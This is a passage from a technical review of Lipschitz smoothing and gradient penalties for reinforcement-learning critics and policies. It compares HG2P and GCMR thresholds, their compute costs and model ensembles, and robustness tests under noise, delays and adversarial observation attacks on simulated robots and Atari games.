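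The third requirement is a hierarchical agent. An agent with a single policy has no $\pi_h$, so neither threshold is defined. The constant limit $1/(1-\gamma)$ would still apply to any agent whose reward is the negative distance to a fixed goal, under the same assumption about the dynamics.

### What the ablation found

The penalty may still work in practice despite these problems. A threshold with a faulty derivation can fall in a useful range, and the penalty's weight was tuned.

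Wang and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it from the full method in two tasks. In Ant Push, the ant has to push a block out of its way, to the right, to reach its goal. The agent learned this task significantly faster with the penalty. In the U-shaped ant maze, final success rates were similar, though slightly higher with the penalty. They suggest that the maze leaves little room for improvement because agents already nearly solve it. Each curve comes from only five training runs, as in the GCMR tests, so the slight advantage is weak evidence that the penalty helps in the maze.

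Both versions kept HG2P's other new component, which favours landmarks from successful episodes, so the ablation separates the penalty's effect from that component's, whereas HG2P's overall scores combine the two. But as in the GCMR ablation, the version without the penalty may also have had fewer critic updates, which could explain part of the difference.

The tests of different penalty weights avoid this problem, as they did for GCMR. In both tasks, a moderate weight raised the success rate, while a very large one limited exploration. Gao and colleagues, using a threshold of 1 and offline data, found that penalising state gradients performed much worse than penalising action gradients. HG2P's success in Ant Push is consistent with the explanation that state gradients are naturally larger and need a looser limit, because its thresholds are usually much higher and its weight is tiny. However,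 the tasks and training methods differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

The ablation does not test whether the higher-level policy's gradient is useful for setting the threshold. The natural comparison would be with a constant threshold, such as 20. The ablation also does not test robustness, since neither task disturbed the ant's sensors or motors, and Ant Push used the same start and goal in training and testing.

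### Agents without a hierarchy

Several recent methods also work without a dynamics model and need only one policy. They either tune the limit by hand or derive something other than a threshold.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026), a safety monitor for robots that learn by imitation, uses spectral normalisation to cap its critic's Lipschitz constant at 2.5. The researchers chose this value from a sweep of four between 1.5 and 3.0. The critic underfitted below 2.0, and performance oscillated above 3.0. As a check, they measured the ratio of output change to input distance over 10,000 random pairs of inputs and found a maximum of 2.31. They take this as confirmation that the cap holds, but a sample can reveal a violation without being able to rule one out. A tuned constant like this avoids every problem in HG2P's derivation, but it needs a new sweep whenever the task or the scale of its rewards changes.

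One can also limit the value function's slope by smoothing the function it is computed from. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) concerns filters that override a robot's unsafe actions. Its value function is built from a margin function, which measures how far a state is from violating a safety constraint. A theorem in the paper shows that if $\gamma$ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, the bound on the value function's slope is proportional to the margin function's slope. The method therefore smooths the margin function to make the value function smooth, much as Blondé and colleagues do with a learned reward. The paper notes that the condition may fail in a learned state representation and that contacts can make the bound weak. This method does not help with the ant, because a reward equal to minus a distance already has a slope of 1.

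Theory can set the strength of a penalty instead of its threshold. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) penalises high-order derivatives of the critic with respect to the action, to control the error in the action gradient that the actor follows. The order of these derivatives depends on the assumed smoothness of the true function. One theorem gives a weight for the penalty, chosen together with a second parameter so that an integration error stays no larger than the critic's approximation and statistical errors. The method has no gradient threshold to set, but the user has to know how smooth the true function is.

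PAVE comes closest to a limit computable from the critic alone. Its bound on the policy's sensitivity, $M/\mu$, uses only the critic's second derivatives, so it requires neither a dynamics model nor a hierarchy. But the minimum curvature that PAVE enforces is chosen by hand, and Lee and colleagues describe the bound as motivation, not as a universal guarantee.

Sonigra and Kumar, who cite HG2P's penalty as related work, use no threshold. They smooth a learned world model instead of a critic, penalise every slope and reduce the penalty's weight during training. After $T$ updates, the weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+T/c}$, down to a fixed minimum, so it halves by $T=3c$. They reason that smoothing helps most while data are scarce and may become too restrictive later. With the same settings for every task, the method raised the average normalised score by 17.7 per cent on a set of simulated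 control tasks with physical measurements as input. This result doesn't show that a critic would benefit in the same way. But a falling weight would suit a critic whose correct slope is unknown, because a wrong limit would matter less as data accumulated.

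## What the two thresholds cost and how they compare

In HG2P, Wang and colleagues call GCMR's way of setting the threshold "particularly costly and often impractical" in complex environments, because a dynamics model needs a lot of data and complex dynamics are hard to learn. They did not test the first reason, and they tested the second only indirectly, by comparing GCMR's model-based gradient penalty (MB-GP) with HG2P's model-free one (MF-GP) in mazes. They also found that MF-GP takes more computing time than MB-GP, even though it uses no dynamics model.

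### Data

GCMR's model learns from transitions the agent already collects, so it needs no extra steps in the environment, but in maze tasks GCMR doesn't use the model for the first 20,000 steps. In the bottleneck maze, where an episode lasts at most 600 steps, that is at least 33 episodes. In the U-shaped ant maze, where training ran for at least 500,000 steps, it is at most 4 per cent of the run. Wang and colleagues introduced the delay to stop inaccurate planning from ruining performance, so the threshold alone might work with an earlier start. HG2P has no model and so avoids this delay, but its first thresholds come from a higher-level policy with random weights.

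HG2P's related-work section adds that model-based methods often need orders of magnitude more data, but researchers usually learn a model in order to need less. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023), a study of agents that train on a model's predictions, describes the purpose as learning more from less real experience. GCMR's results don't support HG2P's claim either, since adding GCMR to ACLG, which has no model, made learning faster on most tasks. The extra critic updates explain part of that speedup, but the model did not make the agent need far more data.

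The model also needs retraining as the ant explores. GCMR does this every 2,000 steps in a maze, so an ant that turns a corner for the first time may spend several episodes in places missing from the model's training data. On open floor, the same leg movement shifts the ant by the same distance everywhere, but GCMR's networks take the ant's position as an input, so they have to learn this from data. A model without that input would have this property from the start, but it couldn't represent where the walls are.

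### Computing time

Wang and colleagues timed 70,000 steps of training in the U-shaped ant maze with and without GCMR.

| Training time in seconds | ACLG with GCMR | ACLG alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 17 | 0 |
| Lower level | 3,603 | 633 |
| Higher level | 855 | 614 |
| Total | 5,065 | 1,846 |

The model accounts for 0.3 per cent of the total time. GCMR as a whole made training 2.7 times as long. It switched on after 20,000 steps, and from then on training took about 3.4 times as long, assuming ACLG's own training time is spread evenly across steps. About 92 per cent of the added time went to the lower level, which gets the penalty, the planning term and five critic updates per actor update. The timings don't separate these three, but the penalty of Gao and colleagues, which has a hand-set threshold and runs equally often, added at most 8 per cent to training time. The extra updates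 and the planning therefore probably account for most of the increase. HG2P keeps the extra updates, so dropping the model does not save the time they take.

About 25 retrainings took 17 seconds in total, which is suspiciously fast. The listed settings are 20 to 50 epochs per retraining. If an epoch were a full pass over the stored transitions, 20 epochs would mean processing around 3,500 batches in about 0.7 seconds. Each retraining probably used far less data, and a more thorough schedule might give a better model. Even if training the model took 50 times as long, it would take 14 minutes, compared with the 50 minutes that GCMR added to the lower level.

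In HG2P, Wang and colleagues timed both penalties in the same maze and report that MB-GP takes less time than MF-GP. They attribute the difference to the extra calculations for MF-GP's two thresholds. Counting derivatives gives the same ordering. One backward pass through a network gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs. MB-GP differentiates one number, the distance to the subgoal, so it needs one pass through one dynamics network. MF-GP differentiates every coordinate of the subgoal, so it needs one pass through the higher-level policy per coordinate, which means two in a maze and three if subgoals are points in three-dimensional space. It must then invert part of the resulting matrix for each sample.

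With 30 state coordinates, the higher-level policy has about 100,000 weights and one dynamics network has about 90,000, so MF-GP's threshold takes roughly twice as much work. Differentiating the critic takes about the same work for both. The total difference should therefore be modest, unless the code differentiates the policy one sample at a time, which would take 256 passes for a batch of 128.

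HG2P also spends considerable time choosing landmarks, so its total training time is a poor measure of how much computation its penalty adds. Both penalties are used only during training, so neither slows the finished agent. A constant threshold would avoid both calculations.

### How accurate the model has to be

Asadi and colleagues show how quickly a learned model's errors can build up over several predicted steps. If each prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, the error after $n$ steps under a fixed sequence of actions is at most

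$$\Delta\,\big(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}\big),$$

where $K$ is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the environment. With $K = 1.1$ and an error of one centimetre per step, a ten-step prediction can be off by 16 centimetres. GCMR's relabelling makes predictions of about this length in mazes. It blends them with the recorded states, giving the predictions at most about a third of the weight, and still had little effect. MB-GP's threshold avoids this growth because it uses a single step, but it depends on the model's derivatives, whose errors the theorem does not limit.

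The threshold can tolerate large errors in those derivatives. In the earlier example of an ant whose policy halves each displacement, the threshold was about 30 times the true slope, so the penalty would flatten a correct slope only if the model underestimated the steepest derivative by that factor. Overestimates, which are more likely with a batch maximum, only make the penalty act less often. A bad model is therefore more likely to stop the penalty from acting than to distort the critic.

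The threshold also needs much less than a full prediction of the next state. The lower level's reward depends only on the ant's position, so a network that predicts two coordinates would be enough. GCMR predicts all 30 because it uses them for relabelling and planning.

This matters for the claim about complex environments. Wang and colleagues tested GCMR on tasks with 7 or 30 dimensions, and they warn that their simple networks might struggle with inputs such as the large point clouds that self-driving cars record. The threshold does not require predicting the next point cloud, which is hard, if the robot knows its position and can predict how its motors will change that position. If the robot doesn't know its position, HG2P's method fails too.

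High-dimensional inputs also loosen HG2P's state threshold. Its factor $\sqrt{N_s}$ grows from 5.5 for 30 state coordinates to 111 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The corresponding factor in GCMR stays the same because it depends on the number of motors. HG2P's experiments use the same kinds of ants, balls and robot arms as GCMR's, so they don't test the claim that a model becomes impractical with high-dimensional observations. They also don't show that MF-GP works with such observations.

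Contacts are a harder problem for MB-GP. When a foot is about to touch the floor or a wall, a slightly different command can change the next position much more than usual. Because the threshold is a maximum, one such sample sets it for the whole batch. If the largest derivative away from contacts is 0.2 metres per unit of command and the derivative at a contact is 2, the threshold rises from 11.3 to 113, and the penalty stops acting almost everywhere. GCMR already computes a derivative for each sample, so it could give each sample its own threshold without extra computation.

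The recent methods described earlier give mixed evidence on learned derivatives. Zhang and colleagues had to train on a simulator's true derivatives, while *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* manages with learned ones, in a use that demands more of them than setting a threshold does. For a robot of moderate size, neither data nor computing time looks like a serious obstacle to MB-GP, but it is an open question whether its derivatives would be good enough in tasks with frequent contacts or camera images.

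### The direct comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the penalties by replacing MF-GP with MB-GP in HG2P and testing MB-GP at several weights. With careful tuning, MF-GP could reach a higher final success rate, which they attribute to the difficulty of deriving MB-GP's bound from a learned model in high dimensions. MB-GP was less sensitive to the penalty's weight, which is an advantage when only a few training runs are possible.

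The difference in sensitivity probably comes from the size of the gradients. A critic's state gradient can be very large near a wall, while action gradients are usually smaller. Because the penalty squares the excess, an excess of 100 would add 10,000 to the loss at the weight of 1.0 that works for MB-GP, but only 1 at MF-GP's recommended weight. MB-GP's low sensitivity could also be partly because its penalty is often zero, though it can't always be zero, since GCMR's final performance depended on the weight.

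MF-GP remained effective in the Large Ant Maze, a double-sized maze where MB-GP helped early in training but performance later declined. Wang and colleagues blame the decline on the learned dynamics. This is plausible because the model has to cover four times the floor area, but two of their other results make it less certain. In the GCMR study, they found that an agent with MB-GP improved steadily in the same maze. HG2P with MF-GP also loses some performance late in training, which they attribute to how it chooses landmarks. It concentrates on successful routes and leaves few landmarks near the maze's first corner, so the ant may run into the wall.

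The agent whose performance declined under MB-GP used the same landmark selection. MF-GP did better under those conditions, so the choice of penalty mattered, but the model may not be the reason. Measuring the model's error as the agent enters new parts of the maze would help show whether it is. So would testing HG2P with no penalty: if a bad model had pushed the threshold so high that MB-GP had no effect, the agent should do about as well as one without a penalty.

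The ranking reversed in the Stochastic Ant Maze, which has random actions. Wang and colleagues credit MB-GP's ensemble with capturing the randomness and note that MF-GP's derivation assumes deterministic dynamics. The first explanation is doubtful because each network in the ensemble already predicts a distribution over next states, and disagreement between networks mainly reflects a shortage of data.

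A well-trained model would adapt to this maze in one way, by lowering the threshold. If a command takes effect only three-quarters of the time, its average effect on the next position is a quarter smaller, so the threshold would also fall by a quarter. MF-GP's formula does not adjust for this directly. But the threshold may be 30 times too high, so a reduction of a quarter is unlikely to explain the result.

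The results from the two mazes don't show how much a dynamics model helps, because the penalties limit different slopes and only MF-GP adds noise to the critic's inputs. MF-GP could win in the Large maze because smoother state values improve the distances between landmarks, regardless of how the threshold is set. A fairer test would compare MF-GP with a constant threshold on the same slope, but that comparison is missing.

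HG2P outperformed GCMR on most of the hard exploration tasks, but Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new landmark sampling, so the overall scores are no better as a test of the two thresholds.

### Replacing an ensemble with one model

GCMR's ensemble of five networks adds little compute, but an ensemble can add a lot for an agent that trains on simulated experience. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* examines MBPO, whose critic learns from simulated transitions generated by an ensemble of seven networks. The paper proposes that the ensemble helps mainly by making the critic smoother, and that a single network could do as well if training smoothed the critic directly.

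Suppose the model predicts a next state $\hat s'$ when the true one is $s'$. If the value function has a local Lipschitz constant $L$, the critic's training target is wrong by at most

$$\gamma\,L\,\|\hat s' - s'\|.$$

A prediction error of 0.02 shifts the target by less than 0.1 when $L = 5$, but can shift it by nearly 10 when $L = 500$. The networks in an ensemble predict different next states, and a critic trained on these predictions tends to be flatter where the networks disagree. On the Humanoid task, the ensemble and a single deterministic network had similar prediction errors, but the critic trained with the ensemble had a much smaller error in its targets. It also had a smaller upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, although such bounds can be far above the true value.

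The study's main theorem turns this into a bound on the error of the final Q-function, but its proof has two gaps. One is that it shows the model's average error is probably below $2\varepsilon$, then treats that probability as the chance that an individual prediction is that accurate. A model could be exact on 99 per cent of transitions and a metre off on the rest, where a foot hits something. Its average error would be one centimetre, but smoothness within a few centimetres would not limit how much the metre-sized errors affect the critic.

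The theorem also adds a squared model error, $4\gamma^2\varepsilon^2L^2$, to a fitting error that is not squared. If all rewards were ten times larger, the model error term would grow a hundredfold and the fitting error tenfold. Taking the square root of the model error term gives $2\gamma\varepsilon L$, so the harm from model error should grow in proportion to the critic's slope. The argument for a smoother critic still holds after both corrections, but only for predictions close to the truth.

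If smoothing limits the critic's slope too much, the critic cannot fit its targets. In a pendulum experiment, the fitting error fell sharply as the permitted Lipschitz constant rose from 100 to 1,000 and then levelled off, while the error due to the model kept growing. The agent did best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000.

The researchers tried two ways of smoothing the critic, using a single deterministic network as the model. One, spectral normalisation, caps the norm of each layer. The other, which they call robust regularisation, resembles the method of Shen and colleagues and searches within a radius of 0.1. It takes one gradient step instead of ten, and 20 steps did no better on Walker.

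The table gives scores on five simulated robots. The published column headings contradict the text and the learning curves, so the headings of the first two columns here follow the text. The last column gives scores for the best of three penalty weights.

| Task | Single network | Ensemble of seven | Single network with robust regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,236 | 4,385 | 4,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,519 | 10,648 | 10,982 |
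| Ant | 1,684 | 4,290 | 4,592 |
| Humanoid | 468 | 4,235 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 2,432 | 3,278 | 3,213 |

Robust regularisation matched or nearly matched the ensemble on every task. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60 per cent of the environment steps. Its small leads on Walker and HalfCheetah mean little, because the researchers chose its weight for each task from the same results. Spectral normalisation scored at most 712 on Humanoid. On Walker, a cap low enough to reduce the error in the targets to robust regularisation's level clearly harmed performance. These results are good evidence for smoothing a critic locally instead of everywhere.

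Robust regularisation took 76 to 78 per cent of the ensemble's time, more than the roughly 70 per cent stated in the text. On Walker, 200,000 steps took 29.6 hours with a single network, 45.4 with robust regularisation and 60.0 with the ensemble. On Ant, the times were 34.0, 48.3 and 62.3 hours. The smoothing therefore adds back about half the time saved by dropping the ensemble.

The most relevant result for the Tongji methods is a control experiment in which adding the same smoothing to a model-free agent on Ant and Walker improved performance only slightly. GCMR and HG2P also train their critics on real transitions, so we should not expect smoothing to give them the large gains that come from protecting a critic against a model's mistakes.

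GCMR would also gain little by giving up its ensemble. If training time is proportional to the number of networks, using one instead of five would save 13 seconds of an 84-minute run. Averaging the five networks' derivatives would be better than picking one network at random. In the earlier example, random errors in the derivatives raised the threshold from 11.3 to about 19. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging would lower it to about 15. Networks trained on the same data share some of their errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

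## Tests under noise, attack and changed conditions

Researchers who smooth critics use "robustness" for three different outcomes. Training may become steadier, with fewer runs that collapse. The trained agent may generalise better to states it rarely met in training. Or it may keep more of its return when something disturbs it after training, such as a noisy sensor, a delayed signal or a heavier robot leg. The guarantees derived earlier cover only this third outcome, and testing it requires changing the conditions after training.

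The second cart shows why such a test is necessary. With $k=2$ it reaches the target in one move, and with $k=1$ it halves the distance at every step. Starting from rest one metre away, the cart earns a return of 0 with $k=2$ and −0.99 with $k=1$. If the position reading arrives one step late, the cart with $k=2$ overshoots and swings back and forth forever, for a return of about −66, while the cart with $k=1$ settles down and earns about −1.3. The slope of the Q-function does not predict this failure, since the action slope is smaller for $k=2$ (0.5) than for $k=1$ (0.99). The policy with $k=2$ is fragile because it turns each metre of position error into two units of command instead of one.

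Gao and colleagues' offline results concern steadier training. GCMR and HG2P mainly report success rates in the training environments. Wang and colleagues credit HG2P's penalty with "improved robustness", but their ablation measured learning speed and final success. In the GCMR study, Wang and colleagues compared critics on shifted states, which tests generalisation but does not measure returns. Their closest experiment to a disturbance test is the maze with random actions. The agent also trains in that maze, so it can learn to allow for the random actions, for example by staying further from walls. A random action can also be very different from the chosen one, and a local bound covers only small deviations.

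Four groups have run more direct tests. One of them, Li, Zhang and colleagues, extended its 2024 work on video games to simulated robots in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025).

| Study | What training smooths | Disturbance in the test | Steepness measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Critic | Changed mass and friction | None, only plots of the critic |
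| Memarian and colleagues | Reward network or policy | Gaussian noise on observations | Average sensitivity of the policy |
| Li and colleagues, games | Critic | Attacks on the game image | None, but some actions certified |
| Li and colleagues, robots | Policy | Noise and attacks on observations | None |
| Barbara and colleagues | Policy | Delays, noise and attacks on observations | Policy's constant, from above and below |

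None of them measured a critic's Lipschitz constant.

### Changed mass and friction

Chen and colleagues combine smoothing with training for the worst case. Their agent assumes that each coordinate of the next state may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from the simulator's prediction, so its training target uses the lowest value in that neighbourhood:

$$r + \gamma \min_{\|\bar s-s'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} V(\bar s).$$

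Finding the exact minimum is too slow. An earlier method, SC-SAC, estimates it by extrapolating from the slope at $s'$, which is unreliable early in training, when the critic's slopes can be large and wrong. Chen and colleagues' method, ELVEn-SAC, instead evaluates the critic at the state reached by the gradient-guided step described earlier. It also adds the smoothness penalty

$$\lambda\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a)\big)^2,$$

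where $\hat s$ is the recorded state shifted in the same way. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, and the states are normalised, so each coordinate moves by half a per cent of its standard deviation. If that shift lowers the value by 1, the slopes in the separate coordinates add up to 200, yet the penalty is only 0.1. The penalty therefore mainly affects very steep places.

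Chen and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robots for a million steps each, then tested them in 121 versions of each simulator, combining 11 settings for mass with 11 for friction. The agents had not trained on these changes. To compute the robustness score, they find the lowest average reward among the versions within a given distance of the original on this grid, then average these lowest rewards over distances from zero to five. The table compares ELVEn-SAC with SC-SAC and with SAC, the standard actor-critic algorithm that both build on.

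| Task | Original simulator: SAC | Original simulator: ELVEn-SAC | Robustness: SAC | Robustness: SC-SAC | Robustness: ELVEn-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,445 | 5,439 | 3,308 | 3,485 | 3,602 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,961 | 9,019 | 6,619 | 6,809 | 6,041 |
| Walker2d | 4,321 | 4,825 | 2,924 | 2,781 | 3,649 |
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,324 | 1,266 | 1,426 | 1,943 |

ELVEn-SAC performed about as well as SAC or better in the original simulators. It raised the robustness score by about half on Hopper and lowered it by 9 per cent on HalfCheetah. Each figure is an average of only four training runs, and most of the improvements were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The gain over SAC on Hopper has the strongest support, with significance at the 1 per cent level. The gains over SC-SAC on Hopper and Walker2d were significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak evidence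 in a study with 24 such comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the smoothness penalty on Hopper by setting $\lambda$ to zero while keeping the worst-case target. This version sometimes failed to beat SC-SAC, while versions with the penalty did better under large perturbations. The penalty seems to help on Hopper, perhaps because worst-case training depends on the critic having reasonable slopes. They did not add the penalty to ordinary SAC, so the results don't show whether smoothing alone would help an agent cope with a heavier body.

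The paper's evidence that the critic became smoother is a set of surface plots on Hopper. The plots vary two state coordinates and hold all other inputs at zero. The surfaces look flatter with a larger $\lambda$, but the plots for ELVEn-SAC and SC-SAC have different vertical scales, and a slice through two coordinates can miss steep regions elsewhere.

### Noisy observations

Memarian and colleagues study imitation learning in which a discriminator's output acts as the agent's reward. They search a small ball around each training state for the point where the discriminator's output changes most, and they penalise that change. In separate experiments, they smooth the policy in a similar way. They never penalise a critic, and their only link to one is a theorem that a smooth reward gives a smooth optimal Q-function under certain conditions.

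After training, Memarian and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the observed state on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Agents trained with a smoothed discriminator kept more of their reward than ordinary imitators and did better than agents trained with noise, even at the best of several training noise levels. Smoothing the policy directly also helped over a wide range of noise. The results are presented as curves, without a table of returns. In repeat tests that limited each disturbance's largest coordinate instead of its length, smoothing the discriminator gave no improvement on HalfCheetah.

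ELVEn-SAC also did worse than SAC on HalfCheetah. Episodes in this task do not end when the robot falls, so the value function may have fewer sharp drops for smoothing to protect against. Neither study tests this explanation.

To check that the policies had become smoother, Memarian and colleagues compute an empirical local constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_J\big(\pi(s),\,\pi(s+\delta)\big)}{r}\right],$$

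where $\delta$ is a random disturbance of length $r$ and $D_J$ is the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Policies with a lower constant generally coped better with noise. But this is an average over random directions, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest one.

The measure also combines how strongly a policy's mean action reacts to a disturbance with how random its actions are. If a policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its actions and a disturbance moves the mean action by $m$, the divergence is $m^2/\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ would cut the measured constant to a quarter without changing how the mean action reacts. The policies in this study learn $\sigma$, so some of the measured smoothness could come from more random actions.

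Random noise is a mild test because it rarely points in the most harmful direction. On the simulated Ant, Li and colleagues found that random noise lowered an ordinary agent's return only from 5,381 to 5,329. When a trained adversary chose noise of the same maximum size, the return fell to −3,107.

### Attacks that look for harmful noise

The method that Li and colleagues developed for game-playing agents, CAR-DQN, targets the narrow error spikes that a small average can hide. It searches a small ball around each recorded state for the observation $s_\nu$ at which the critic is furthest from its target:

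$$\max_{s_\nu}\Big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s_\nu,a)\Big|.$$

The method then gives more weight to the transitions in the batch with the largest errors. Because the target is the same throughout the ball, if the error is below $e$ everywhere in it, no two values there differ by more than $2e$. The method therefore smooths the critic without a term for its slope.

They tested it on four Atari games with attacks that change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. Their ablations let us separate the effect of the search from the effect of the extra weight on large errors. The table gives scores in RoadRunner, which they call the most challenging game.

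| Training error | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no search | 43,795 | 0 |
| Search, equal weights | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Search, more weight on large errors | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Search, only the largest error in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

The search accounts for most of the robustness. Giving extra weight to large errors adds to it, but using only the largest error makes the agent much worse because most of the data is ignored. Under Li and colleagues' theory, training should minimise the largest error, but these results support local smoothness more strongly. Without an attack, the weighted version did about as well as ordinary training, or better, in all four games.

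The attacks use the agent's own network to make its preferred action less likely. Each frame is attacked separately, without planning across frames to lower the final score, so a stronger attack might do more damage. Certificates partly address this concern. For the version of CAR-DQN that uses guaranteed bounds in its search, Li and colleagues proved that in at least 97 per cent of frames in three games, and 76 per cent in RoadRunner, no permitted attack could change the preferred action.

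The method has a certified version and a version that searches with gradient steps and has no certificates. Both kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under attacks of the size used in training. Under attacks five times larger, the certified version still scored 21, while the other lost every point. In RoadRunner, even the certified version's score dropped to 28,588 under attacks three times larger, while RADIAL-DQN, an earlier defence, kept 42,162.

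In the robot tests, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the policy, so these results don't test a smoother critic. The tests are much harder, though, because two of the six attacks use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the finished agent, and so adapt to each defence. The table compares ordinary training with the gradient-search version of their method, CAR-PPO. "Worst return" means the lowest return under any of the six attacks.

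| Task | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: worst | CAR-PPO: no attack | CAR-PPO: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 | 336 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

These gains are large, and only Ant loses return without attack, by about 7 per cent. But the gains depend on careful tuning. On Walker2d, the three settings for how strongly to favour the largest errors gave worst returns of 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362, and the table lists the best. WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence, had a worst return of 1,064 on that task. Its return under random noise was 4,347, so a test with random noise alone would have made it look almost as robust as CAR-PPO.

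### Limiting the policy instead of the critic

Barbara and colleagues build a Lipschitz limit into the policy network and do not constrain the critic. On the pendulum, the unconstrained policy could no longer hold the rod upright when its observations arrived a tenth of a second late. A policy with a limit of 4 could, much as the gentler cart coped with delay. It also kept the rod upright under a small attack on the observations, while the unconstrained policy failed. Because the simulator is differentiable, they could compute for each policy the noise that most reduced its reward over a sequence of steps. Policies with higher limits were generally less robust to this attack.

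In the Pong tests, the disturbance grew until the policy lost. A policy with a Lipschitz bound of 10 scored 19.5 without disturbance, compared with 20.1 for an unconstrained network. Making it lose took about twice as much random noise as it did for the unconstrained network, but more than ten times as much adversarial noise, measured by the length of the noise vector. The game's score is not differentiable, so the attacks maximise the change in the policy's output instead, and may miss more damaging disturbances.

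Comparing the policies' measured constants with their performance shows that Sandwich layers did far better than spectral normalisation.

| Policy network | Certified limit | Largest ratio found | Score without attack | Attack needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
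| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |

The spectrally normalised network in the first row lost nearly every point, although its Lipschitz constant is at least 6.05. The Sandwich network in the second row won comfortably with a constant of at most 5, so too little steepness cannot explain the first network's failure. It more likely failed because limiting every layer separately rules out many useful policies that satisfy the same overall limit. With both limits at 100, the two networks had almost the same measured steepness, but the Sandwich policy withstood attacks twice as large. A Lipschitz constant is therefore only a rough guide to robustness, even for the network that chooses the actions.

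### When smoothing goes too far

A limit that is too strict can make a policy both less capable and less robust. In Pong, tightening the Sandwich limit from 10 to 5 lowered the undisturbed score from 19.5 to 17.5, and slightly smaller disturbances could then beat the policy. Barbara and colleagues note that the stricter networks may not have finished training, so longer runs might close some of this gap. More training may not help on the pendulum, where the best policy is not smooth.

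*POISE* (2026) gives more recent evidence from smoothing a critic. It builds on the work of Lee and colleagues, who showed that flattening a critic can make its best action move further. POISE penalises the value lost by keeping the previous best action after the state has changed. For a small change of state, this loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,u^\top B^{-1}u,$$

where $u$ is the change in the action gradient and $B$ is the curvature of the value's peak. The earlier critic $2sa-2a^2$ and its flattened version $sa-0.5a^2$ both lose 0.005 when $s$ changes by 0.1. The penalty therefore gives no credit for that flattening, while a penalty on $u$ alone would.

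The study tested POISE with TD3 on six simulated tasks. POISE reduced the oscillation score on all six, by a factor of 5.9 on average. When the researchers tuned the penalty's weight for each task, the return on Hopper fell by 11 per cent, from 3,595 to 3,208. When they used one weight for all tasks, it fell by 26 per cent, to 2,672.

One variant penalised the squared movement of the best action, regardless of how that movement affected value. On Walker2d it lowered the oscillation score from POISE's 0.36 to 0.22, but it also lowered the return from 4,503 to 2,583 because it suppressed changes of action that the robot needed.

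### Recent work on critics and physical robots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a critic's Lipschitz constant while keeping the rest of training the same, then measured return under disturbance, in simulation or on a physical robot. *POISE* comes closest, but it controls how the critic's best action moves, not the critic's Lipschitz constant.

In one test, the robots had to hold each action for four steps. POISE lost 42 per cent of its return on Hopper and 34 per cent on Walker2d, while every other method lost at least 81 per cent. This advantage far outweighs POISE's lower return on Hopper without disturbances. However, the test closely matches the penalty used to train POISE, which measures how much is lost by keeping an old action.

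The results were less favourable to POISE when observations were delayed by one step. Its return rose by 2 per cent on Hopper but fell by 24 per cent on Walker2d, where the other methods lost between 11 and 43 per cent of their return. For noisy observations, the study reports how smooth the actions remained but not how much return the agents kept.

Panda and colleagues estimated a critic's Lipschitz constant for a simulated drone trained to withstand disturbed actions. As adversarial disturbances increased, the constant estimated from neighbouring samples fell from 6.05 to 5.58, but the 95th percentile of the critic's state-gradient norm rose from 8.07 to 8.40. A true Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than a gradient norm measured in the same units, so either the units differ or the samples missed places where the critic changes steeply. Experiments that vary a critic's constant would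 need a more reliable way to measure it.

Studies that set a Lipschitz constant directly usually set it for the policy. Wu and colleagues let the user choose the policy's constant in imitation learning and warn that more robustness may reduce performance somewhat. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) limits the actor's weights. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind on humanoids mainly aimed to reduce oscillations. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested a four-legged robot with sudden changes of command, but it also had a smoothed policy, so its success on real hardware is not evidence for smoothing a critic.
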